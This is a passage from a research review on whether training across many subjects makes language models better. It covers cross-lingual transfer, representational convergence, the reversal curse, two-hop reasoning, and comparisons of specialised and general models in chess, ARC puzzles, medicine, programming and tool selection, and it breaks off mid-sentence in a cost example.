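Anthropic found a similar trend in 2025 when it gave its models the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and recorded which internal features became active. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. The comparison involves only two models, which may differ in more than size.

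Shared features should let a model learn a fact in one language and use it in another. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LiveCLKTBench* with facts too recent for the models to know. They collected films, songs and sports matches from at least six months after a model's training data ended, and dropped any that the model could still describe correctly. They then trained the model on documents in one language about the rest, and asked it four-option questions in other languages. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the new language, among those the model got right in the training language.

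Six models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had average transfer scores ranging from 57% to 75%. Guessing alone would give 25%, and a rough correction for this puts the range at 42% to 66%. Scores were lower for Japanese and Mandarin than for English, French and Spanish. Larger models did better in every family tested, but the gains got smaller with size.

This is fairly good evidence that size increases sharing, at least up to a point. But a match result reported in French and Japanese is the same piece of knowledge in two wordings, while chemistry and law are different knowledge. Sharing between languages could help a larger model simply because it wouldn't have to store the same fact several times, which would also fit the storage explanation.

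### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose more broadly that neural networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as pictures and text, are converging on the same internal statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things; here the shadows are pictures and sentences.

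A network represents each input as a list of numbers. Two networks' lists can't be compared directly, because they may have different lengths and the same position may mean different things. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which inputs each network places close together. For each input i, they find its k nearest neighbours in both networks, S₁(i) and S₂(i), and calculate

alignment = average over i of (number of inputs in both S₁(i) and S₂(i)) / k

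Suppose k is 10, and a vision model receives 1,000 photographs while a language model receives their captions. If the models agree on four of the ten nearest neighbours of a harbour scene, that scene contributes 0.4 to the average. Neighbours chosen at random would contribute about 0.01.

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more closely aligned with one another. Language models that predicted text better were more closely aligned with vision models and did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer ways of representing the world work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

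The strongest criticism is that size inflates many measures of alignment. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that making networks wider or deeper can raise the scores by itself. Depth matters partly because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best score will tend to be higher for the deeper networks even if every match is due to chance.

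To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that, for example, captions no longer matched their pictures, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, different networks still placed the same inputs near each other, even when one network processed pictures and the other text. However, the distances between those neighbours did not match, and most of the convergence in global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of inputs, disappeared.

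Global convergence is still in dispute. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that its disappearance after correction can come from how the correction handles the best match over layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

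Other critics accept that models align but reject the conclusion about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that events in the world are not representations, so a network's representations can't converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence between models doesn't establish a single underlying reality, and that some of the convergence may reflect spurious correlations.

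The dispute over global structure matters more for connectedness than the dispute over Plato. Near neighbours are mostly inputs on the same topic, such as two harbours. The relation between harbours and insurance contracts is part of the global structure, where the evidence for convergence is weakest. Even perfect alignment would not show that knowing one subject helps with another. Two encyclopedias could group their articles identically without the article on enzymes making the one on contracts easier to understand.

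### Facts learned in one direction

The simplest test of combining knowledge uses a single fact. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't do this.

They invented 30 facts for each order, such as that a certain Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and wrote each in 30 ways. In some facts the name always came before the description, and in others it always came after. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked about the facts in both orders:

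| Order in training | Same order in the question | Reverse order in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one, so they had not even partly learned the reverse. This was true of GPT-3 models of several sizes, up to 175 billion parameters. In a related experiment on instructions, Llama models with 7 to 30 billion parameters scored above 80% in the trained order and below 7% in the reverse order.

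Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each name came first in the training data.

Influence functions gave a matching result. Grosse and colleagues invented a country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. A passage had less influence on the model's ability to name the president when it put his name first. Deleting the rest of the sentence did not change the remaining influence, so that influence came from the name alone rather than the fact. They suggest that a network processes words it has already read mainly in its lower layers and forms the details of its predictions in its upper layers. If so, learning about a name while reading it would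 change different parameters from those the network needs to produce the name.

Models can easily reverse a statement when it appears in the prompt, so the curse does not mean that they can't understand the logic. Changes in training help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, answered about 80% of reversed questions on one task, while Llama answered none. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

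These results are evidence that models don't automatically connect what they learn, and that making them larger doesn't fix this. The problem matters most for rare facts, because a large training set will contain most famous facts in both orders, so a model can learn each direction separately. Golovneva and colleagues note that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts appear only a few times.

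### Two-hop questions without written reasoning

A two-hop question, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?", requires two facts. The model has to recall that the friend is Thierry and then recall when Thierry was born. Researchers often require an immediate answer so that the model has to combine the facts inside the network.

Two-hop questions require a model to combine two facts. Larger models are more likely to know both facts, so they would do better on these questions even if they were no better at combining facts. Researchers therefore measure the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong even though it can answer both parts separately. Press and colleagues, who introduced the term, found that this gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

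Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled exactly what their models learned. They extended the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li by giving each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training data also included examples that combined two facts. For others, it contained only single facts. These are the results for the second group:

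| Parameters | Single facts | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93% | 1% |
| 354 million | 94% | 1% |
| 774 million | 94% | 1% |

Combined examples helped only with the people they described. With the best mixture of examples, the smallest model answered 76% of two-hop questions about people from the first group whom it had not seen in fine-tuning, but still only 1% of those about the second group. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations with particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

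These models are tiny, but larger ones have failed in similar tests. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents. All four learned the facts perfectly. They answered two-hop questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they couldn't. They sometimes succeeded when one of the two facts was real, which suggests that facts from ordinary training are easier to combine than facts from brief fine-tuning.

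Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always help either. In later work in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Guessing among the three years gives 33% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 unrelated tokens.

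Leading models have since become much better at combining real facts. Models were asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 9.7%, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. On three-step questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. Gemini's figures are less certain because users can't fully switch off its reasoning.

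GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. One question starts from Belgrade's airport, moves to the inventor it is named after, then to the number of letters in his surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 30%. When the question instead started from Einstein's birthplace and used the river there to identify Belgrade, Astra's score fell to 20% and Sol's to 0%.

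So current models can combine facts without writing out the steps, but it is less clear that size is the reason. The developers have not published these models' parameter counts, and newer models also differ in data, training and design. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on the two-hop set than the older Opus 4.

### More steps of computation

Some of the improvement comes from more computation rather than more parameters. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the two-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The added numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the network more tokens to process before it answers.

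This could matter because an ordinary network runs through its layers in order, once for each token. Suppose it identifies the friend as Thierry in layer 20, but retrieves birthdays in layer 10. By the time it has the name, it has already passed the layer that could retrieve his birthday. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies that found this sort of failure, in which a network identifies the linking person but its later layers don't use the result.

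A looped network gets another chance to join two facts on its second pass, which may be one reason for Astra's improvement. But *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that looping alone is not enough. A standard transformer and an ordinary looped one both answered almost no two-hop questions correctly if the linking person or thing had never appeared in a two-hop training example. Zhang and Chen then built looped networks that pass the link to the second loop as a token, as if the network had just read the name. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when the training covered only the answers. When the training covered every token, as it does for language models, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the networks still remembered both facts.

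Writing out the reasoning has much the same effect. Once a model writes "Thierry", the name is part of the text, and the network can look up the birthday starting again from its first layer. Reasoning models write out such steps before they answer, so they can combine facts that training never linked.

The failures are therefore weaker evidence against the connectedness hypothesis than they first seem. A model with no stored link between a chemistry fact and a legal question may still use the fact if it recalls it while reasoning. Broad knowledge would then help the model answer questions, even if it didn't help the model learn. Experiments that measure transfer by the loss on ordinary text would miss much of this benefit, because the model predicts that text without reasoning first.

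The model still has to retrieve the right fact. A two-hop question names its starting point and describes each step, but a lawyer's question about a contaminated river doesn't specify which chemical fact would settle it.

### Edited facts and scattered clues

If a model's knowledge were connected, changing one fact should change whatever follows from it. Researchers can replace a fact by adjusting a small part of a trained network. If they change whom the model names as British prime minister, it should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse.

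In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that models edited to hold a new fact usually recalled it but failed badly on questions that depended on it. Cohen and colleagues found the same problem in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which tests about 5,000 edits. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the methods that changed parameters.

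One explanation is that the model stored the consequences separately, so the edit didn't reach them. But editing is also crude. It makes a small part of the network produce a new answer to a particular question, which isn't how the model learned the original fact. The failures show that the links aren't automatic, but not how much linking occurs in ordinary training.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) gives a contrary result. The researchers fine-tuned models on documents that each stated the distance between a known city and one called only "City 50337". No document named the city or contained enough information to identify it. Afterwards, a model could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without written reasoning or any of the documents in its prompt. In other experiments, models trained on the results of single coin tosses identified the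 coin as biased, and models trained on individual inputs and outputs of a mathematical function described the function. The method was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex rules, so size may help with this kind of combination.

Training rewards a link between facts only if the link makes some of the training text easier to predict, which is apparently why models can infer that City 50337 is Paris and yet fail to work out a friend's birthday. Treating City 50337 as Paris makes every distance easier to predict, so all the documents push the model's parameters in the same direction, much as each distance helps correct the others in Landauer and Dumais's story of the three houses. By contrast, a model can predict "Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry" and "Thierry was born in June" perfectly well without ever connecting them.

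This makes the connectedness hypothesis more precise. Models should link subjects whose texts share an underlying pattern, as those on mathematics and programming would, but not subjects whose facts could merely be combined. Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, in the medical papers Swanson read, would probably have been an example of the latter.

### A method from another field

Reasoning models have made at least one well-documented discovery by bringing methods from one field into another. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitably scaled square grid give slightly more than n pairs. According to Physics World, Erdős thought the limit was n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

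In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. According to OpenAI, the proof applies ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies generalisations of the whole numbers, to an elementary question in geometry. The mathematician Tim Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics", and the number theorist Arul Shankar said it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Quanta Magazine also says that the ideas came from a distant branch of mathematics, and that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

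The fields were already known to be connected. Erdős's own grid construction relies on number theory, because counting unit distances in the grid means counting the ways to write a number as the sum of two squares. The mathematician Noga Alon had also remarked that problems of this kind are closely connected to deep questions in number theory. Specialists were surprised by how far the connection went. One mathematician told The Decoder that number theory has more bearing on such questions "than we suspected".

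The case shows that a model can use specific knowledge from one field to solve an important problem in another. General reasoning skill would not have been enough, since the model could not have used algebraic number theory without knowing any. This is good evidence for the weak form of the connectedness hypothesis. But we can infer little from it about whether most pairs of subjects are useful to each other, because both fields belong to mathematics and a company has an incentive to publicise its successes and not the problems where distant ideas did not help.

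It is also weak evidence about the effect of model size. OpenAI has not published the model's parameter count, and the model reasoned at length in writing, so we can't tell whether a smaller model with the same knowledge and more time would have found the proof. To find out, researchers could give models of several sizes the same unsolved problems and the same reference works on number theory, and count how often each model used those works successfully.

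## Can a specialised model match a general one?

Networks trained only on chess still outplayed leading language models in tests from October 2026. This is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the connectedness hypothesis, which implies that no specialist can match the best generalist. But most models that people call specialists started out as general models, so their successes don't show that breadth is unnecessary. Newer general models have also overtaken specialists in finance, medicine and programming contests.

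### Three kinds of specialist

A developer can build a specialised model by training a new network from scratch on one subject, as with chess programs that learn only from chess games. A developer can also give a general model further training on one subject. The remaining option is to shrink a general model, either by pruning it (deleting parts of its network) or by distillation (training a small model to imitate its outputs).

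Only specialised models trained from scratch can show whether broad training is necessary. A model adapted from a general one has already learned grammar, arithmetic and some of every school subject, and a pruned model keeps some of the parameters learned in broad training. A distilled model may start from random parameters, but its teacher's outputs can pass on what the teacher learned from other subjects, as can training examples written by a general model.

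Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best AI systems in most fields are general ones, and that developers usually make a model for one field by fine-tuning a general model rather than training one from scratch. They tested whether there might be a good reason for this.

### A task that networks learn in pieces

Their main experiment extends the parity puzzles that Michaud used earlier to test the quantization model. The skills in those puzzles were independent, but in the new version, simple tasks combine into a harder one.

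Suppose, for example, that the string is 1 0 1 1 0 0. Task A is to say whether positions 1 and 4 contain an odd or even number of ones. Both are 1, so the answer is "even". Task B is the same for positions 3 and 6, which contain 1 and 0, so the answer is "odd". The composite task covers all four positions, which contain three ones, so the answer is "odd". A network that has learned A and B doesn't need to look at the four positions again, because an even number plus an odd number is odd. Extra digits at the start of the string identify the tasks to do, but the network isn't told which positions matter.

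In the real experiment, the strings had 64 digits. Each of four simple tasks depended on four positions, and the composite task depended on all 16. When Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on equal amounts of all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion.

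The composite task is so hard because partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, since the last digit changes the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, and training provides almost no information about which is right. A simple task has only 635,376 possible sets of four positions. Once a network can do all four simple tasks, it only has to combine their answers to do the composite task.

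More parameters did not make up for a missing layer. Among networks that trained on all five tasks, those with two hidden layers and about 26,000 parameters learned the composite task 27 times out of 40. Networks with one hidden layer succeeded 19 times with about 9,000 parameters and 16 times with about 26,000, and they learned more slowly. The second layer probably helped because it can combine answers that the first has worked out. One-layer networks can't do this, yet nearly half still learned the composite task, so practice on the simple tasks must also have helped in some other way.

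This is good evidence that breadth can be necessary in practice, even with a huge amount of training on the target task. But the additional tasks were the components of the composite one, and unrelated parity tasks might not have helped at all. Training a specialised model on a whole subject will usually cover the components too, since a pharmacology textbook, for example, explains the chemistry it relies on. The result is a stronger argument against training only on the hardest part of a subject than against training on one subject.

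Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They add that narrow training works in many fields. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

### Pruning, distillation and starting from scratch

The researchers then compared three ways to make a small model that predicts Python code. They trained networks of nine sizes from scratch on Python files, and distilled others from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also took a general Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, deleted at least half of its neurons, and trained what was left on Python until it recovered. For a given final size and amount of Python training data, the pruned models had a substantially lower loss than the other two kinds.

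This is useful to a developer who already has a general model, but it doesn't show that breadth caused the advantage. The comparison leaves out all the text, including code, that the Llama model learned from before pruning. A model trained on Python alone with the same computation might have done as well. Michaud and colleagues also didn't adjust the training settings for each network size, and they call the finding tentative.

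Pruning also worked best on a much simpler problem, recognising handwritten even digits. The researchers required 97% accuracy and started from a network that could recognise all ten digits. Pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch, and it was the only method that consistently reached the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

The choice of which parts of the Llama model to delete mattered little. Michaud and colleagues estimated how much each part contributed to predicting Python, removed the least important parts, and compared this targeted pruning with removing parts at random. Targeted pruning was better at first, but further training closed the gap. By the time one targeted network had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, its randomly pruned counterpart was at 1.301. If the model had neurons specific to Python, random deletion should have done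 lasting damage.

Michaud and colleagues end with two possible explanations of why general models can do many different jobs. The models may have learned many separate circuits, each for a particular job. Developers should then be able to move the circuits for one job into a small model with little loss in performance. Or the models' intelligence may come from a single unified algorithm, in which case it could be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. This resembles the difference between Epoch AI's contingent and deep worlds. The random-pruning result doesn't show which explanation is right, because a network could have many separate circuits and still spread each of them over the same neurons.

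### Proteins and ARC puzzles

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is probably the best-known specialised scientific model. In a 2020 contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. It has roughly 93 million parameters, was trained on protein sequences and structures, and used nothing from a general language model. The other programs in the contest were also specialised, so the result shows that a narrow model can be excellent, but not how a general one would have done. AlphaFold 2 also uses broad information within its field, because it compares each protein with related ones from many species.

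ARC puzzles allow a more direct comparison. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), a network with 27 million parameters solved 40.3% of the original set, ARC-AGI-1, which was better than many commercial language models at the time. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. It revises its answer up to 16 times, so it partly replaces parameters with repeated computation. Another system, CompressARC, has no earlier training and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, reports that CompressARC solves about 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

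None of these three inherited anything from a language model. But general models have pulled far ahead on the harder second set, ARC-AGI-2:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| CompressARC | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 8% |
| Best entry in the 2025 contest | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 85% |

The Tiny Recursive Model's score is from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, and the best entry's score is from ARC Prize. The Opus figure is from ARC Prize's post about the contest, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, and the GPT-5.5 figure is from TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2*, an online list of scores. The conditions varied, and contest entries had to run very cheaply, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such large gaps. The small networks did succeed on the first set, but their success didn't carry over to puzzles that were harder for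 everyone.

### Chess

Sruly Rosenblat's *When Smaller Models Win* (2026) argues that language models play chess badly because most of their parameters and training serve other purposes. By contrast, Leela, a 240-million-parameter network trained only on chess, plays at a near-superhuman level even without searching ahead.

Chess also shows that a model doesn't need broad training to benefit from size. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) cites work by Ruoss and colleagues on transformers trained only on chess positions and Stockfish's evaluations of them. Stockfish is a leading chess program. The transformers played better as the networks and the training data grew. This improvement might have come from links within chess, better general abilities or more room, but it couldn't have come from links between chess and other subjects, because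 the transformers were trained only on chess.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, combined a specialist with a generalist. Their system, QUEEN, joins Leela to a small general language model with 3 billion parameters. The language model first learned to read information about the board from Leela's internal representations. It then went through repeated rounds of training in which it analysed the positions its best moves led to and learned from the combined analysis. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings from 32 games per system:

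| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

The median grandmaster has a rating of 2730 on the same scale. A gap of almost 500 rating points implies that QUEEN would score about 95% against Gemini. The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

QUEEN got its language ability from a general model, but most of its chess ability came from Leela. In an early version, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, which contains the same information about the position. The share of tactical puzzles in which the system avoided a mistake on the first move fell from 74% to 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the first few thousand explanations that QUEEN learned from, but these were not essential. A version that started with template sentences based on Stockfish's analysis was stronger after four rounds,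 at 2497 compared with 2346.

QUEEN was worse than Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol at explaining its moves. A Sol judge rated QUEEN's use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for Gemini and 3.61 for Sol. The judge may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that this is a weakness, because their training method can't teach QUEEN to describe ideas it has never seen described.

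Other chess specialists have succeeded only at narrower tasks. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) adapted a general 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could solve almost no chess puzzles. They trained it on Stockfish's solutions, with explanations written by Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting model, C1, found the right first move in 48.1% of puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.8% when it had to solve the puzzles without Stockfish's help, and GPT-5 scored 76.7%. When Bhaskar and colleagues had C1 play whole games, it lost all 32.

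KinGPT, an even narrower model with 25 million parameters, can only solve chess puzzles. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that on beginner puzzles it beats recent open language models with chess training. The researchers built it to warn that if a model can do this well by matching patterns, a high puzzle score is poor evidence that a model understands chess.

### Specialists in finance and medicine

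In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that was a rare attempt to train a large language model for one industry from scratch. Only about half of its training text was financial, and the rest was general. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT at judging the tone of financial news and at answering questions that require calculations from company reports. But GPT-4 may also have had many more parameters and much more training, so this doesn't show that a more even mixture of subjects was the reason.

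The best-known medical models are adapted generalists. Their scores on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, show how much the result of a comparison depends on its date:

| Date | Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Adapted from Google's PaLM 2 | 86.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with elaborate prompts | General | 90.2% |
| April 2024 | Med-Gemini | Adapted from Google's Gemini | 91.1% |
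| November 2024 | o1-preview | General | 96.0% |

Each new record came from a newer general model or an adaptation of one. Comparing an adapted model with the general model it was adapted from is a better way to measure what the medical training adds. In 2024, Jeong and colleagues made this comparison for a range of open medical models. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were significantly better than their base models in about 12% of comparisons and significantly worse in about 38%. The base models had already learned from a lot of medical text, so extra medical training had less to add than it would for a model that had seen none.

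### Programming contests

OpenAI made a direct comparison between a contest specialist and a later, more general model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, which the company built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. Its starting point was o1, a general reasoning model. OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems and a hand-designed strategy for choosing which solutions to submit. The company measured the effect of each step in simulated contests from the website CodeForces:

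| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full selection strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 added 541 points, but only 134 came from the extra training and the rest came from the procedure around the model. The next general model, o3, scored another 510 points higher without such a procedure.

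The IOI results were similar. With the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, and o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was simple but slow and compared the results, a method it had learned in training.

This is strong evidence that a general approach can overtake a hand-designed one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of broad training. OpenAI used far more computation to train o3 than o1, and also trained o3 extensively on programming. Both systems had broad training, so neither shows what a model trained only on code could do.

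Hand-designed strategies can still help general models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) had OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b write many solutions. Their software grouped the programs by behaviour, ranked them and chose which to submit. This was enough for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. Only the software was specialised, and the model's parameters stayed the same.

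### Choosing software tools

AI agents often have to choose from thousands of software tools, such as services that book flights or look up the weather. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained small Qwen models to make this choice. An answer counted as correct only if it included every tool the request needed and no others. Their 8-billion-parameter model answered 41.5% of requests correctly, up from 20.5% before training. Meta's general Llama 4 Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, reached 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods.

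The specialist started as a general model, and Maverick wrote its practice examples. Maverick also helped decide which tools counted as correct, so the specialist had learned the test's conventions from the model it later beat. Maverick dates from April 2025 and received only instructions and a few examples. The comparison shows that training for a task can matter more than a 50-fold difference in size. It doesn't show how a current general model would do, or how Maverick would do with the same training.

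Zhou and colleagues also tested the specialist on tools it had not seen. It stayed ahead of Maverick on three other collections but trailed on a fourth, TaskBench, by 72.8% to 80.6%. TaskBench comes from different fields and requires several tools per request. The researchers conclude that breaking such a request into steps takes some knowledge of the field. The specialist's ability to match a step to a tool's description transferred better.

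### How long general training should last

A developer can train a model on general data first and specialised data afterwards. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple studied how to divide a fixed training budget between the two stages. They sorted web text by topic into 16 groups of roughly equal size. They then trained one model on all the groups for D tokens, made 16 copies, and trained each copy on one group for D′ tokens. This uses D + 16D′ tokens in total. Each token of general training improves all 16 specialists, but a token of specialised training usually improves its one specialist more.

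The fitted formula gave a recommended general-training share of 47% (340 billion of 720 billion tokens) for models with 1.3 billion parameters, and 63% (220 billion of about 350 billion) for models with 2.7 billion parameters and the same computation. For each test question, a simple program selected the specialist with the closest topic. The specialists scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than a general model of the same size trained on the full number of tokens. The 2.7-billion-parameter specialists also beat a general model with 6.7 billion parameters by 0.6 points.

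Seto and colleagues also trained specialists with no general stage, which comes closer to testing whether breadth is necessary. Because the groups are equal in size, a specialist that starts from scratch sees as much text on its own topic as a general model does under the same total budget. The general model sees all the other topics as well. The table shows which did better, along with the number of own-topic tokens per parameter, calculated from the budgets:

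| Topics | Parameters | Own-topic tokens per parameter | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3 billion | 6 to 17 | General model |
| 2 similar | 1.3 billion | 35 | General model |
| 2 dissimilar | 1.3 billion | 35 | Specialists |
| 16 | 125 million | 100 | Specialists |

When a model had little text on its own topic relative to its size, adding text on other topics helped a lot. When it had plenty, adding text on a similar topic still helped, but adding text on a dissimilar one hurt. This fits the weak form of the connectedness hypothesis and counts against the idea that breadth always helps.

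Some of the harm probably comes from competition for room in the network. In another experiment, Seto and colleagues had a very small network memorise two phone books of 80,000 random entries each. When the books shared no entries and training was short, the best results came from training one network on both books for 20 to 40% of the time, then training a separate copy on each book for the rest. More joint training lowered accuracy because one network couldn't hold both books. Random phone numbers have no links to one another, so limited room alone can make it worthwhile to specialise.

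Larger models needed more general training before splitting them into specialists was worthwhile. The strong form of the hypothesis predicts this, because it holds that a larger model benefits more from training on other subjects. But the result could also have two other explanations. Larger models have more capacity, so topics would start to compete for it later, and they need more text of any kind. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to train some specialists on extra text about their own topic instead of the general stage.

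### Tasks that favour specialists

The task matters more than the subject in many of these comparisons. *Exstill* (2026), which describes a computer chip for small models, says they suit work that is "narrow, repetitive and well defined", such as sorting messages into a fixed set of categories or calling one tool in a set format. This is consistent with the tuned Qwen model's results, since it won at choosing a tool from a short list but lost at planning a complicated request.

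A specialised model won't necessarily match general ones just because a task has a fixed set of answers. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) compares 19 general models with Jev, a model that makes structured decisions instead of writing free text. Jev came close to the leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. On MathQA, a test of mathematics problems, it came last, 17.7 points below the median of the leading models. Both tests offer a list of answers, but MathQA requires more steps of reasoning to choose one. Jev specialises in a type of answer rather than a subject, so its MMLU score isn't evidence that a model can do without broad knowledge.

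Specialists also do well when a computer can produce and grade unlimited practice. Stockfish can judge any chess position, so QUEEN's developers could draw on about 400,000 positions in each round of training. No existing program can judge every medical treatment in the same way. General models can benefit from automatic grading too, as o3 did in programming. Tang and colleagues attribute language models' weakness at chess partly to a shortage of good written reasoning about it in their training data. A specialist's lead may therefore reflect other developers' neglect of the subject, and it can disappear once they put in the same effort.

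For the connectedness hypothesis, the most important feature of a subject is whether outside knowledge can affect the answer. Fodor argued that evidence for a scientific belief may come from anywhere, but in chess the position and the rules determine the best move, and ARC puzzles are nearly as self-contained. A doctor's decision, however, may depend on arithmetic, on what a patient means by "dizzy", or on a drug's price. The successful specialists that learned from scratch worked on problems with clear boundaries, such as games, puzzles and the shapes of proteins. Their success refutes the claim that top performance needs breadth in every subject, but breadth could still be necessary for it in subjects such as medicine and law.

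## When is a specialised model good enough?

A specialised model can be good enough for a job without matching the best general model. For a company that sorts millions of emails, a more accurate model is worth the extra money only if the mistakes it avoids would have cost more. Even if knowledge is deeply connected, and training on other subjects makes a model better at sorting emails, the company might not need the improvement.

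The case for specialised models is weaker when a job spans several subjects or when nobody can define it in advance. Some researchers would handle such jobs with many specialised models and a coordinator, but the coordinator may need the general knowledge that the specialised models lack.

### Success rates and the cost of failure

Suppose a specialist costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while a generalist costs 20 cents and succeeds 98% of the time. To keep the example simple, these figures are the same for every job. Each job also has a required success rate and a cost of failure. The expected cost of doing it once is

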